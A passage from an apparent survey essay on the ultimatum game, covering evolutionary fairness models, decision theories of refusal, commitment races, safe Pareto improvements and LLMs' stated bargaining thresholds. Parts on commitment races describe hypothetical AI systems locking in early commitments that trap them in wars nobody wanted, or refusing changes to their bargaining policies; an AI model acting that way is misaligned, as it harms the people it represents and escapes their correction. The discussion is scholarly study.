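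The unravelling stops if the proposer is unsure of the responder's payoffs. Suppose a supplier sells a part every month for a fixed number of months, and the buyer doesn't know whether the part costs 20 or 50 dollars to make. A supplier with a cost of 20 would gain by accepting 40, but the buyer would then know the cost and could offer barely more than 20 from then on. By refusing, the supplier keeps the buyer unsure of the cost. *Commitment through Incomplete Information in a Simple Repeated Bargaining Game* (1993) shows that such a seller can credibly refuse any price below its highest possible cost until very near the end, provided that its discount factor is above 0.5. Above that level, in a long game, a gain in every later round is worth more in total than the same gain today.

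### Learning with mistakes

The players discussed so far work out their best moves, but individuals in evolutionary models each have a fixed offer and a fixed acceptance threshold. Strategies that earn more become more common through imitation or reproduction. In a single anonymous encounter, a lower threshold never earns less than a higher one, so we might expect thresholds to fall until responders accept every offer.

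Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, found that this need not happen. They simulated a large population of proposers and another of responders dividing a pie of 40 units, with a minimum offer of 1. A strategy's share of its population grew in proportion to how far its earnings exceeded the population's average. A small fraction of each population kept learning the wrong behavior, as if they had mistaken the game for a different one, and chose at random among the 40 possible offers or thresholds.

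When the simulation began with every strategy equally common, the result depended on how often responders made these errors compared with proposers. If responders made ten times as many, nearly all proposers ended up offering 9, a little over a fifth of the pie. They offered 7 if the error rates were equal, 2 or 3 if responders made a tenth as many errors, and 1, the subgame-perfect offer, if responders made a hundredth as many.

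This happens because proposers lose more from their mistakes than responders do. A proposer who offers too little loses most of the pie, so low offers soon become rare. Once they are rare, a responder who would refuse them loses almost nothing, and errors produce new responders of this kind as fast as learning removes them. Enough of them remain to make low offers unprofitable, although responders refuse almost no offers. Gale and colleagues argue that responders will make more errors than proposers, because they have less at stake and so are less careful. When they made error rates depend on the stakes, the offer settled at 9 for all 16 parameter settings.

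A two-offer version of the game shows how fragile the result is. A high offer gives each player 2, and a low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if she accepts. Errors push responders toward an even mix of accepting and refusing low offers. Against that mix, a low offer earns the proposer 1.5 on average, which is less than the 2 from a high offer. High offers survive if responders are more than about 5.8 times as error-prone as proposers. But if an accepted low offer earns the proposer 5 instead of 3, low offers average 2.5 against the same mix, and the population goes to the subgame-perfect outcome whatever the relative error rates. Gale and colleagues warn against taking the 20 percent figure seriously, since a different pattern of errors would change it.

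### When past acceptances are known

In that model, refusing survives because responders lose so little by it. In *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000), refusing benefits responders because proposers can learn which offers a responder has accepted before.

Their simplest version also has only a high and a low offer. In a population of fair players, who make high offers and refuse low ones, a second kind of player may appear who also makes high offers but would accept low ones. As long as everyone offers high, both kinds earn the same, so the second can spread by chance. Once it is common, players who make low offers can take over, and the fair players disappear.

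Now suppose that proposers sometimes find out who accepts low offers and offer those players slightly less. Players who would accept low offers then earn less than fair players, so they can no longer spread by chance and allow low offers to spread after them. Even a very small reduction is enough to prevent this. Fair and low-offering populations are then both stable, and random disturbances favor the fair one in the long run.

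The full simulation had 100 players, who could have any offer and acceptance threshold that added up to no more than the whole pie. They played about 50 rounds in each role per generation and had offspring in proportion to their earnings. A fraction w of the players heard about each accepted deal. A proposer offered the smaller of his usual amount and the lowest amount he knew the responder had accepted, and occasionally offered a little less. Offers and thresholds fell almost to nothing when w was zero, and both approached half the pie as w rose.

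No two players had to meet twice, so refusing a low offer can benefit a responder later even if the next proposer is a stranger. But her record consists of the offers she has accepted, so refusing only keeps a low acceptance off it. Accepting one low offer can lower many later ones.

The equal split at high w also depends partly on the limit that Nowak and colleagues imposed on the sum of offer and threshold. They acknowledge that without it, proposers who knew every threshold would end up offering almost the whole pie. They justify the limit by saying that nobody should demand more as a responder than they keep as a proposer.

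### Fairness without a reputation

*Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (Rand, Tarnita and colleagues, 2013) simulates 100 players who know nothing about each other's past, so reputation has no effect. Each plays everyone else once in each role. Strategies with higher payoffs are more likely to spread, but when selection is weak, players copy each other almost at random, as they might if they couldn't tell who was doing well. Occasionally a player switches to a random offer and acceptance threshold.

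Over a range of settings, offers averaged 30 to 50 percent of the pie and thresholds 20 to 35 percent, much as in experiments. Rand and colleagues explain the thresholds by comparing strategies in pairs. Suppose Ann offers $4 out of $10 and accepts no less than $4, while Bob offers $3 and accepts no less than $3. When Ann proposes, she keeps $6 and Bob gets $4. When Bob proposes, Ann refuses and both get nothing, so she finishes ahead by $6 to $4. Accepting his offer would have given her $3 more but Bob $7 more, leaving her behind by $9 to $11.

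If random strategy switches are rare, the population seldom contains more than two strategies, and these pairwise contests determine which one spreads. With very weak selection, the most successful strategy is to offer and demand a third. If switches are very common, every strategy is present, and it is best to offer half and accept anything. Intermediate switching rates combine features of both outcomes. At a rate of 2 percent, the most common strategy offers 37.5 percent and demands 25 percent.

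Ann's advantage disappears if a third player, Cat, offers 4 and accepts anything. Cat does as well as Ann against Ann and better against Bob. In a population of N players, refusing an offer of a share x improves a responder's position relative to the average of the others only if x < (1 − x)/(N − 1), which simplifies to x < 1/N. With 100 players, that means offers below 1 percent. The model therefore depends on players like Cat appearing rarely or spreading slowly.

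Rand and colleagues also ran an online experiment with 140 people. Those who found it harder to tell who was successful in their daily lives offered more and demanded more, as the model predicts for weak selection. Those who thought first impressions were unreliable offered more but did not demand more, as it predicts for frequent switching. This is weak support for the model, because answers to two survey questions are a very indirect measure of the conditions under which people learned to bargain.

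### Testing the models against real thresholds

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, argue that the results of both error-based models depend too heavily on the random changes. A player who switches draws a new offer and threshold from the whole range, averaging about half the pie. Since selection pulls both toward zero, the random draws push them up whether or not fairness has any advantage. When they limited each change to a tenth of the pie in either direction, average offers and thresholds fell considerably.

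Weakening selection further raises the averages again, but it can produce any average between zero and half, so matching the experiments this way proves little. It also worsens the fit in other respects. With weak selection and rare changes, members of a simulated population are nearly identical at any moment, while the population drifts across the full range over time. Real groups vary much more internally and differ much less from each other. Average offers in the simulation also fall below average thresholds almost as often as they exceed them.

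A model that matches the averages well may not be the only one that does. *Fairness in Multi-Proposer-Multi-Responder Ultimatum Game* (Krakovská, Hanel and Broom, 2024) derives responder shares of 31.8 or 36.8 percent from one-shot competition among many proposers and responders, with no evolving population.

The full distribution of thresholds is more informative. If refusing never brings a benefit and persists only through error, higher thresholds should always be rarer than lower ones. Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled eight experiments in which people stated their thresholds, and found more thresholds between 25 and 50 percent of the pie than below 25 percent. They also tested whether random mistakes by selfish people could explain the refusals. Such people should accept an offer of zero half the time and any positive offer more than half the time. In data from eleven other experiments, people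 accepted zero less than half the time and refused some low positive offers more often than they accepted them.

Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that refusing must bring some benefit in any successful model. The evidence against purely error-based models is strong, but it may not fully apply to the model of Rand and colleagues, who report that the most common strategy in their simulations often has a threshold well above zero. Gale and colleagues also have a partial defense, because they never claimed that laboratory subjects have finished learning. They think subjects arrive with habits from everyday bargaining, where turning down money can protect a reputation for toughness, but this still implies that refusing was useful somewhere.

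### Being the kind of responder who refuses

Akdeniz and van Veelen favor commitment as the explanation for refusal. Each refusal loses the responder money, but being known to refuse brings better offers. They revised the model of Nowak and colleagues so that a proposer knows the responder's threshold with probability s, whether from the responder's record or from other cues. They also dropped the limit on offers and thresholds, and let the highest threshold that proposers are willing to match evolve.

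Suppose a proposer knows the responder's threshold with probability s. He offers exactly the threshold when he knows it and 4 out of 10 when he doesn't. A responder with a threshold of 3 gets 3 if he knows it and 4 if he doesn't. If she raises her threshold to 4, she always gets 4, which is better whenever s is above zero. If she raises it to 5, she gets 5 when he knows it and nothing when he doesn't, which is better than always getting 4 only if s is above 0.8. Thresholds therefore rise toward the usual offer even if proposers only occasionally know them. Proposers then have to offer somewhat more than the average threshold, because thresholds vary and proposers lose a lot when an offer is refused.

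In the simulations, offers and thresholds rose as s increased. When proposers always knew the threshold, responders could demand nearly everything, as in the unrestricted version of the earlier model. Akdeniz and van Veelen doubt this would happen in reality, because proposers can also commit, and more easily than responders can. They also treat s as fixed, although responders would want to hide low thresholds and advertise high ones. Agents that can read or predict each other's policies would make s unusually high.

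Commitment explains the thresholds better than errors do, and it is consistent with people refusing less often when the proposer had no fairer option. But the simulations show only that commitment could have produced this behavior.

### Mixed populations of people and AI agents

If thresholds spread by imitation, AI agents with fixed policies could change how people bargain. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) simulates 100 human proposers and 100 human responders, with AI agents added to either group. Proposers offer 50 or 10 percent of the pie, and each responder has one of those two shares as a minimum. The simulated humans tend to copy successful members of their own group, including the AI agents, whose policies never change.

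Song and colleagues compare three kinds of agent. The numbers below are for the strongest selection they tested, where the simulated humans almost always copy whoever earns more.

| AI agent | Policy | Number needed for fair offers and demands |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional proposer | Always offers 50% | No number works |
| Unconditional responder | Always demands 50% | At least 58 |
| Adaptive proposer | Offers 50% only to responders who demand it, and 10% to the rest | About 8 |

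By these figures, AI agents would have to make up 37 percent of responders (58 of 158), but only 7 percent of proposers (8 of 108) if they are adaptive. With the weakest selection tested, a single AI responder was enough.

The unconditional proposer fails because it offers everyone the same amount. A human responder who accepts 10 percent gets both the AI agents' generous offers and the humans' low ones, so she earns more than one who rejects low offers. The AI responder works by making low offers less profitable for proposers, and the adaptive proposer works by making high demands more profitable for responders.

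The ranking of the three agents is more believable than the exact numbers. If all 100 human responders accept 10 percent and 58 AI responders refuse it, a low offer succeeds in 100 of 158 cases and earns 0.9 × 100/158 = 0.57 of the pie on average, more than the 0.5 from a fair offer. Low offers earn less than fair ones only if there are more than 80 AI responders. Similarly, if all the human proposers offer 10 percent, a high demand earns more than a low one only if there are more than 25 adaptive proposers. The model also includes random switches in strategy, which could in principle tip the population earlier, but with selection this strong, the new strategies would have to spread despite a clear disadvantage.

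The adaptive proposer was also less reliable across different payoffs and strengths of selection. Fairness took over almost completely in about 50 percent of the cases tested, compared with 88 percent for the unconditional agents. That comparison favors the unconditional agents, since their cases combined up to 100 AI proposers with up to 100 AI responders. But the adaptive proposer also has an advantage, because it always predicts the responder's threshold correctly. Song and colleagues used no human participants and left out the cost of running the agents.

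The adaptive proposer makes fair offers common without being generous, because it gives each responder the least she will accept. A program that searches for the best deal for itself that the responder will accept does much the same. When such proposers can recognize a responder's threshold, they give 10 percent to one who accepts anything that leaves her no worse off and 50 percent to one who reliably holds out for half.

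## Refusal when the proposer can predict the responder

A responder may not need a reputation to profit from a policy of refusing low offers. If the proposer can read or simulate her program, he knows which offers she will accept before they first deal with each other. A program that rejects anything less than half can then get 5 dollars out of 10 in a single encounter, without refusing any offer.

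But if an offer of $1 arrives anyway, the program can take the dollar or get nothing, and refusing can't change an offer the proposer has already made.

### Three decision theories

Yudkowsky compares what the responder should do under three theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory ranks acts only by their effects, so a responder who follows it accepts even 1 dollar, and a proposer who knows this offers 1 dollar.

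Under evidential decision theory, the responder chooses the act that would be the best news. Before the offer arrives, it would be good news to learn that she refuses low offers, because a better offer would then be more likely. Once she has seen the offer of 1, learning that she refuses it would only mean learning that she will get nothing, so she accepts here too.

Logical decision theories treat a choice as the output of a procedure that other agents may also have worked out. If the proposer has worked out the responder's procedure, her answer to a $1 offer not only determines whether she gets the dollar but also influenced whether he offered so little. Under the "updateless" versions, she counts both effects even after seeing the offer, because she follows whichever policy would have been best before it arrived.

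If the players know each other's procedures and offers run from 1 to 9, Yudkowsky expects these results:

| Proposer's theory | Responder's theory | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal or evidential | Causal or evidential | 1 |
| Logical | Causal or evidential | 1 |
| Causal or evidential | Logical (updateless) | 9 |
| Logical | Logical | No settled answer |

In the third row, the responder first looks for a policy that will earn it 10 and finds none. It then finds that refusing every offer below 9 will earn it 9. The proposer simulates the responder's answer to every possible offer and sees that only 9 will be accepted. He offers 9 because keeping 1 dollar is better than keeping none.

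In the last row, each player wants the other to treat its policy as fixed. Yudkowsky calls this "precommitment warfare", and neither side has an obvious way to win.

A causal theorist will reply that refusing an offer already made only loses money, even if it is profitable to be the kind of responder who refuses. Under causal theory, a responder should still make Schelling's bet if she can bind herself before the proposer studies her, because the bet causes the better offer. Causal and logical theory therefore agree on what a designer should do when she writes an acceptance policy and then shows it to the proposer. They disagree about a responder who never bound herself and learns that the proposer has already predicted her. For software, the designer usually chooses first, so much of the dispute has little practical effect.

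The accuracy of the prediction matters more. Suppose the proposer foresees the responder's policy with probability r and otherwise offers 1. Refusing everything below 5 earns the responder 5r on average, and accepting everything earns her 1, so refusing is better if r is above 0.2. If a proposer who can't foresee her policy offers 4 instead, accepting everything earns her r + 4(1 − r) on average, and refusing is better only if r is above 0.5.

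If the proposer could not have offered more, the responder has no reason to refuse, even if the proposer can accurately predict her response. Yudkowsky says that logical decision theory tells her to accept 2 dollars in that case, and people do refuse less often in that situation. Similarly, a farmer should not reject a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain. A robot built to demand 9 dollars is different, because giving in to it rewards building such robots. But a responder can follow this advice only if she can tell whether a low offer comes from a designed demand or a natural limit.

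### Refusing at random

A responder who refuses everything below 5 gets nothing from a proposer who sincerely believes that 4.99 is fair. One who accepts everything invites an offer of 1. Yudkowsky's informal suggestion lies in between. If she thinks 5 is fair, she accepts any offer of 5 or more, and accepts a smaller offer q with probability

p = (5/(10 − q))^1.01.

If the exponent were exactly 1, the proposer would average (10 − q) × 5/(10 − q) = 5 whatever q he offered. The extra 0.01 changes his average to 5 × (5/(10 − q))^0.01, which is slightly below 5 and decreases as he offers less.

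| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average amount lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 83.2% | 4.99 | 3.33 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 62.2% | 4.98 | 1.24 | 3.78 |

(Yudkowsky gives 4.98 and 3.32 for an offer of 4 because he first rounds the probability to 83 percent.)

The rule is meant to stop the proposer from profiting from a low offer, not to equalize the players' average payoffs. The responder still bears nearly all the loss from an unfair offer. With an offer of 2, the responder averages 3.76 less than with an equal split, while the proposer averages 2 cents less.

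The amount lost depends on how far apart the two players' ideas of a fair split are. If the proposer thinks a 6–4 split in his favor is fair, they lose 1.68 dollars between them on average. If he thinks 4.99 dollars is fair for the responder, they lose 2 cents on average. If she instead rejected every offer below 5 dollars, they would lose all 10 dollars in both cases.

Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) gives an earlier version of the idea that doesn't involve chance. Two programs play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which they get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. One of them offers a deal in which it defects once, so that it gets 14 and the other gets 9. The other should refuse, although 9 is more than 8, because accepting would invite the same offer from everyone. But it can accept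 a deal that gives it 10 and the greedy program 11, because the greedy program still gets less than the 12 it would have got from the fair deal.

In the discussion that followed, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each player what the *other* player thinks is fair for them. If the responder thinks a 5–5 split is fair and the proposer thinks 6–4 is, he gets 5, she gets 4, and only 1 dollar is lost. But the proposer's own idea of fairness no longer affects his payoff, so he loses nothing by exaggerating it. The responder in an ultimatum game couldn't use this rule anyway, because she can't accept her 4 dollars and destroy one of his.

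The exponent of 1.01 is also a very weak deterrent. An offer of 3 earns the proposer 4.98 on average from a responder who follows the rule, but 7 from one who accepts everything. If the proposer can't tell them apart, offering 3 earns more than offering 5 once about one responder in 120 accepts everything. With an exponent of 2, that share would have to exceed 42 percent, but an honest offer of 4 would be refused 31 percent of the time instead of 17. Yudkowsky suggests that people may refuse low offers more harshly than his rule prescribes because some responders are easy to exploit.

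A proposer can use the same method against an excessive demand. If the responder accepts nothing below 9, the proposer can offer 9 with 55 percent probability and 1 otherwise. She then averages 4.95, slightly less than she would get by settling for 5.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who tried random refusal in a pay negotiation. The employee told the company how likely they were to stay after each possible performance grade, with a 90 percent chance for an average grade. The grade was average, a ten-sided die came up 6, and the employee stayed. The method works only if the employer believes the employee would have left on a bad roll. A program whose code the other side can read can more easily show that it would follow through.

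### Attempts at a derivation

Yudkowsky's rule takes the fair amount as given. He wrote in 2016 that no one had derived a formal solution for two logical agents from scratch in any plausible system. He also accepted that his rule would waste some money, because Armstrong had proved that no bargaining method can both always avoid waste and give the players no reason to lie about their preferences.

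A derivation might come from the theory of program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program can cooperate if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defect otherwise. Two copies then cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting a different program. However, cooperation fails if the programs differ even trivially. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) removes this weakness with programs that use provability logic to reason about each other. These programs can cooperate with programs whose code is different, and they never cooperate with one that defects.

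The ultimatum game is harder because the players have to choose among many efficient splits. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes folk theorems, which show that players with suitable commitments can reach in equilibrium any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what they could guarantee alone. In the 10-dollar game, these outcomes include 5–5, 9–1 and 1–9. Reading each other's code makes agreements enforceable but does not reduce the number of equilibria.

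*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turns Yudkowsky's fairness principle into a theorem. Each player has a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. If these sets meet a continuity condition, they have at least one outcome in common, and the players choose a shared outcome such that no other is better for everyone. In one example, two players would get 1 each from full cooperation, but each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8. For every unit a player falls short of 1.1, it insists that the other get a tenth of a unit less than 0.8. They end up with about 0.77 each. The theorem doesn't explain where the notions of fairness come from, and it can leave several outcomes to choose from.

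A 2022 proposal called the ROSE value, for "random-order surplus extraction", produces an equal split. Each player's figure is the amount it could extract by committing first, if the other then did the best it could and the two could pay each other. Each player receives half of the largest possible total, plus half the difference between its own figure and the other's.

In the 10-dollar game, the proposer could get all 10 dollars by committing to offer 0, and the responder could get all 10 by committing to refuse anything less. These amounts are equal, so each player gets 5. In the dictator game, the responder has nothing to commit to, so she could get nothing this way and the proposer gets all 10. By this measure, the right to refuse is worth 5 dollars, compared with at most 1 in the standard solution.

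Giving one player a button that destroys some of the other's payoff can change the ROSE value only if the harm depends on what the other player does, such as whether they concede. The value's inventor proved that it is the only reasonable solution in a special case where one player can do nothing except pay the other, but had no argument that self-interested agents would reach it in general. The ROSE value produces a 5–5 split by giving both players an equal claim to commit first, which is itself an assumption about fairness.

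### Is refusal a threat?

A forum debate in July 2026 raised an objection to refusing unfair offers. People who recommend refusal usually also say that a rational agent should ignore threats, because giving in invites more of them. But a responder who will leave both players with nothing unless she gets 5 seems to be making a threat. Refusing would cost her money, and she commits to it only because she expects the commitment to change the proposer's offer. The proposer had planned to offer 1 because he wanted more money, and he had no wish to hurt her. If he ignores her threat and she carries it out, both have followed the standard advice and get nothing.

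One reply is that a threat has to make someone worse off than they would be by default. If the default is that nobody gets any money until both agree, a refusal leaves the proposer where he started and isn't a threat. But if the default is that the responder does what is best for her once she has the offer, refusing $1 leaves him $9 worse off. The rules of the game don't determine which default is right, and nobody in the debate had a formal way to choose.

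Others appealed to social norms. Warning a burglar that you will call the police isn't a threat in the objectionable sense, because people accept that response to burglary. Likewise, they might accept a responder refusing offers below half, but not one refusing offers below 9. This fits the way people use the word "threat", but it relies on a shared norm, which is missing when the players disagree about fairness. They can't derive one from the payoffs alone. If Bob doubles all the numbers that describe how much he values apples, he will make the same choices, but an "equal" division of the numbers will give him fewer apples.

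A third reply is that the case for refusing assumes the proposer can accurately predict the responder. A stranger who knows nothing about the responder's policy can't do that, so refusing his offer of 2 dollars only loses the responder 2 dollars. This gives people good reason to be cautious about refusing, but it doesn't answer the objection for programs that can read each other's code.

The most useful reply is to drop the rule of ignoring all threats and instead refuse them at random. Suppose two drivers are heading toward each other, and each loses 100 if they crash. If only one swerves, the swerver loses 1 and the other gains 5, so tossing a coin to decide who swerves is worth 2 to each. If the other driver commits to going straight, you can swerve 97 percent of the time. His average is then 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, less than the 2 he would get from the coin toss. You average about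 −4, which is much better than the −100 from never giving in.

Under this policy, the agent's response depends on the size of the demand, so it doesn't have to decide whether the demand is a threat. It still has to set a figure for the fair outcome and estimate the other side's payoffs. If it sets the figure too high or gets the payoffs wrong, it will cause more crashes than necessary.

### The race to commit first

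If agents give in to commitments they learn about, each has a reason to commit before the other does. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) applies this to agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. Whether an agent commits "first" depends on what it knows when it commits, not on the date, because a program that binds itself before learning anything about its opponent hasn't had the chance to give in.

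Agents risk committing before they have thought enough. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve early to punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war that neither wanted. The same thing happens on a small scale if a responder binds herself to refuse anything below 5 and a proposer binds himself never to offer more than 4.

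Kokotajlo holds these claims tentatively and notes the objection that damaging fights are fairly rare among people today. He replies that a program, unlike a person, can make a drastic commitment just by changing its code.

One proposed solution is for an agent to commit before examining the other side, so that the other side's commitments can't influence its own. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally relied on this idea. Its author then found a potentially fatal flaw, and now argues only that the proposal could keep a small clash between commitments from escalating. Another suggestion is a waiting period during which agents can still withdraw their commitments, though the withdrawals could start another race.

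Random refusal limits the damage if the responder adopts it before the race begins. It still produces a deal 83 percent of the time against a proposer who is bound to offer 4.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach reduces the harm from a disagreement without resolving it. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off as they would have been, however they would have played the original game. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea for players who send representatives to play on their behalf. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two parties who would otherwise fight over a territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of winning equals its chance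 of winning the war. Neither gives up its military advantage, and both avoid the fighting.

Players may be unable to reach an ordinary agreement because they disagree about what would happen without it. In an example from Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper, two players each choose to dare or swerve.

| Choices | Original payoffs | Replacement payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
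| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Suppose each player expects to be the one who gets 5. No fixed deal will satisfy both, because that would take a total of 10 and they can produce at most 8 together. The replacement avoids this problem by not specifying who wins. The players first commit to the payoffs on the right for each combination of choices, and then each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper.

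These payoffs are possible because the second player also has a third action, conceding, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose it alone, but if the first player then transfers 3 to the second, the payoffs become the 5 and 3 in the second row. When both write "dare", a lottery decides whether they actually clash (5 times in 12) or both swerve, giving each player an average of −2.

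Every replacement payoff is half the original plus 2.5. The players therefore face the same choices with the same relative rewards, and should play the same way. If they would have clashed in the original game, they will make the corresponding choices in the replacement game and lose 2 instead of 9.

This conclusion rests on two assumptions: players ignore options that are always worse than some other option, and they play games with the same structure in the same way. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows that someone choosing between such games doesn't need to know which equilibrium the players would pick. The commitments also have to be enforceable. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check afterward from what the players did, which a court could enforce without examining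 anyone's decision process.

### Why the 10-dollar game resists improvement

A refusal in the ultimatum game destroys 10 dollars, but an agreement to save that money may not be a safe improvement, because it can change the players' incentives. Suppose the responder uses the random rule, and the players agree in advance to split the money equally whenever the rule results in a refusal. An offer of 4 then earns the proposer 0.832 × 6 + 0.168 × 5 = 5.83 on average, more than the 5 he gets from a fair offer, so he will make low offers. If the responder instead gets the whole 10 after a refusal, the proposer's incentives don't change, but she earns more by refusing than by accepting almost any offer.

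Sauerberg and Oesterheld's reasoning shows that the problem is general. To preserve the players' incentives, the replacement must multiply each player's payoffs by a positive number and then add a constant, using the same two numbers for all of that player's payoffs. The 5–5 and 6–4 splits already hand out all the money, so the replacement can't improve either split for one player without making it worse for the other. It must therefore leave the proposer's 5 and 6 unchanged. The only rule that does this leaves all the proposer's payoffs unchanged, including the 0 after a refusal. The same goes for the responder.

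Their solution is to bring in an outside investor. Suppose the investor thinks the players have a 10 percent chance of failing to agree. The players play the ultimatum game on paper and promise the investor the 10 dollars if the paper game ends in a refusal. That promise is worth 1 dollar to the investor, who might pay 90 cents for it. The players each keep 45 cents whatever happens. Every outcome is now better for both by the same amount, so their incentives haven't changed. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that such improvements exist in nearly every game whose total payoff can vary. However, the investor runs the risk that the players may have already agreed to accept, which would make the promise worthless.

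### When to accept an improvement, and which one

A player who expects a safe improvement might still reject it for fear of losing bargaining power. DiGiovanni and colleagues study this with programs that renegotiate. Each program has a default way of playing. If both programs can renegotiate, they first work out the outcome their defaults would produce. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs name the same improvement on it, they carry out that improvement. Otherwise they play their defaults.

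DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that for any program that can't renegotiate, a player has a renegotiating program that it expects to do at least as well. The main condition is that the player is sure others won't treat the program worse than its default because it is willing to renegotiate. A player who expects the other side to demand more once it knows that a clash will do little damage doesn't meet that condition, and may be right to refuse.

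The programs must also name the same improvement. In one example, two assistants schedule a meeting for their clients. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first client and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both clients get 0. Suppose each assistant insists by default on its own client's favorite slot. Both clients would be better off with any of the three slots than with no meeting, but the first assistant may want to settle every clash with slot 1 and the second with slot 2. This repeats the original disagreement, and if neither gives way, they fall back on their defaults and both clients get 0.

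DiGiovanni and colleagues' partial solution starts from the lowest payoff each player could get in any efficient outcome, which here is 1 for each client. Under similar assumptions, a player never does worse by being willing to renegotiate at least that far, because even the other side's favorite efficient outcome would give the player that much. Both assistants should therefore accept slot 3 as a last resort. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) describes the guarantee as each player's least preferred trade. The 2025 paper also proves that the players can't count on anything better, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

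In the 10-dollar game, this guarantee is worth nothing. A 10–0 split in either direction is efficient, so each player's lowest efficient payoff is 0, the same as if the responder refuses. The guarantee becomes valuable when failure is worse than the worst possible deal. If a failed negotiation also cost each side 5 dollars in legal fees, the guarantee would raise each side's guaranteed payoff from −5 to 0.

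Agents may also rule out such improvements before they meet. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, warns that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might lock in commitments incompatible with safe improvements, or weaken the other side's reasons to agree to them. A program committed to rejecting any change to its bargaining policy, for example, would have to turn down the lottery and fight for the territory. A companion guide, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026), outlines how to test models for such behavior.

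## How language models respond to offers, for themselves and for users

To find out which offers a large language model will accept, researchers ask it for a threshold or make it offers and see how it replies. Two programs that can read each other's code can predict which offers will succeed, but no line of a language model's code contains its acceptance threshold. A small change in the model's instructions can also change its answer.

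### Thresholds that models state

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six language models what share of a sum they would offer as proposers and the smallest share they would accept as responders. The sum was 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 dollars, the other player was a person or another AI model, and the model either played for itself or advised a user. These combinations gave 16 versions of each question. They put each version to each model 50 times (100 times in the early runs), each time in a new conversation.

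| Model | Average offer | Average lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 mini plays close to the standard solution as both proposer and responder. Mistral 7B requires nearly half of the total as a responder and offers well over half as a proposer.

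When the sum grew tenfold, the stated threshold fell by 5 to 7 percentage points in DeepSeek-R1, Gemma and the small Llama. People also refuse a given share less often when more money is at stake. The threshold hardly changed in GPT-5 mini or Mistral, and it rose in the large Llama. That rise comes entirely from the case in which the large Llama plays for itself against another AI, where a line fitted to its answers rises from about 2 percent at 10 dollars to about 53 percent at 10,000 dollars. In the other three cases, its threshold fell from about 7 percent at 10 dollars to almost nothing at 10,000 dollars. It's hard to think of a preference that would produce this pattern.

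Judging by the averages, each model would accept its own typical offer, but DeepSeek-R1's advice to users is an exception. It told users to offer another AI about 10 percent, whatever the sum, but its own threshold for accepting an offer from a person was about 27 percent of 10 dollars and 13 percent of 10,000 dollars. A user who followed this advice with a DeepSeek responder that applied these thresholds would get no deal at any of the four sums.

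Araujo and Uhlig calculate how much of the best possible payoff each proposer loses. They assume that people refuse anything below 25 percent, and that an AI responder refuses anything below the average threshold that the same model stated. They suspect the losses are large because training for politeness makes the models give too much away. That explanation fits the Llama models, but several of the losses come from offers that are too low. The DeepSeek adviser loses everything against another AI because its 10 percent offer is below the responder's threshold. GPT-5 mini, playing for itself against people, loses about 60 percent, mostly because it offers them only about 18 percent on average.

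The calculation can also overstate the loss. When GPT-5 mini advises a user who faces another AI, its offers and its stated thresholds both average less than 1 percent. The calculated loss is still 96 percent, because most of the offers fall slightly below the average threshold.

These thresholds are answers to a survey question. In experiments with people, responders who committed to a threshold in advance refused more often than those who saw the offer first, and models may show a similar gap. The six models are also small or superseded (five ran on an ordinary laptop), so their thresholds are weak evidence of the level at which a current agent would refuse.

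### Generosity or fear of refusal

Araujo and Uhlig describe offers of well over half as an "altruistic" mode. In the January version of their paper, they suggest that it comes from training in which people reward a model for being helpful. In a later version, *How does AI Distribute the pie?* (2026), they write that these offers "actually reflect acceptance risk".

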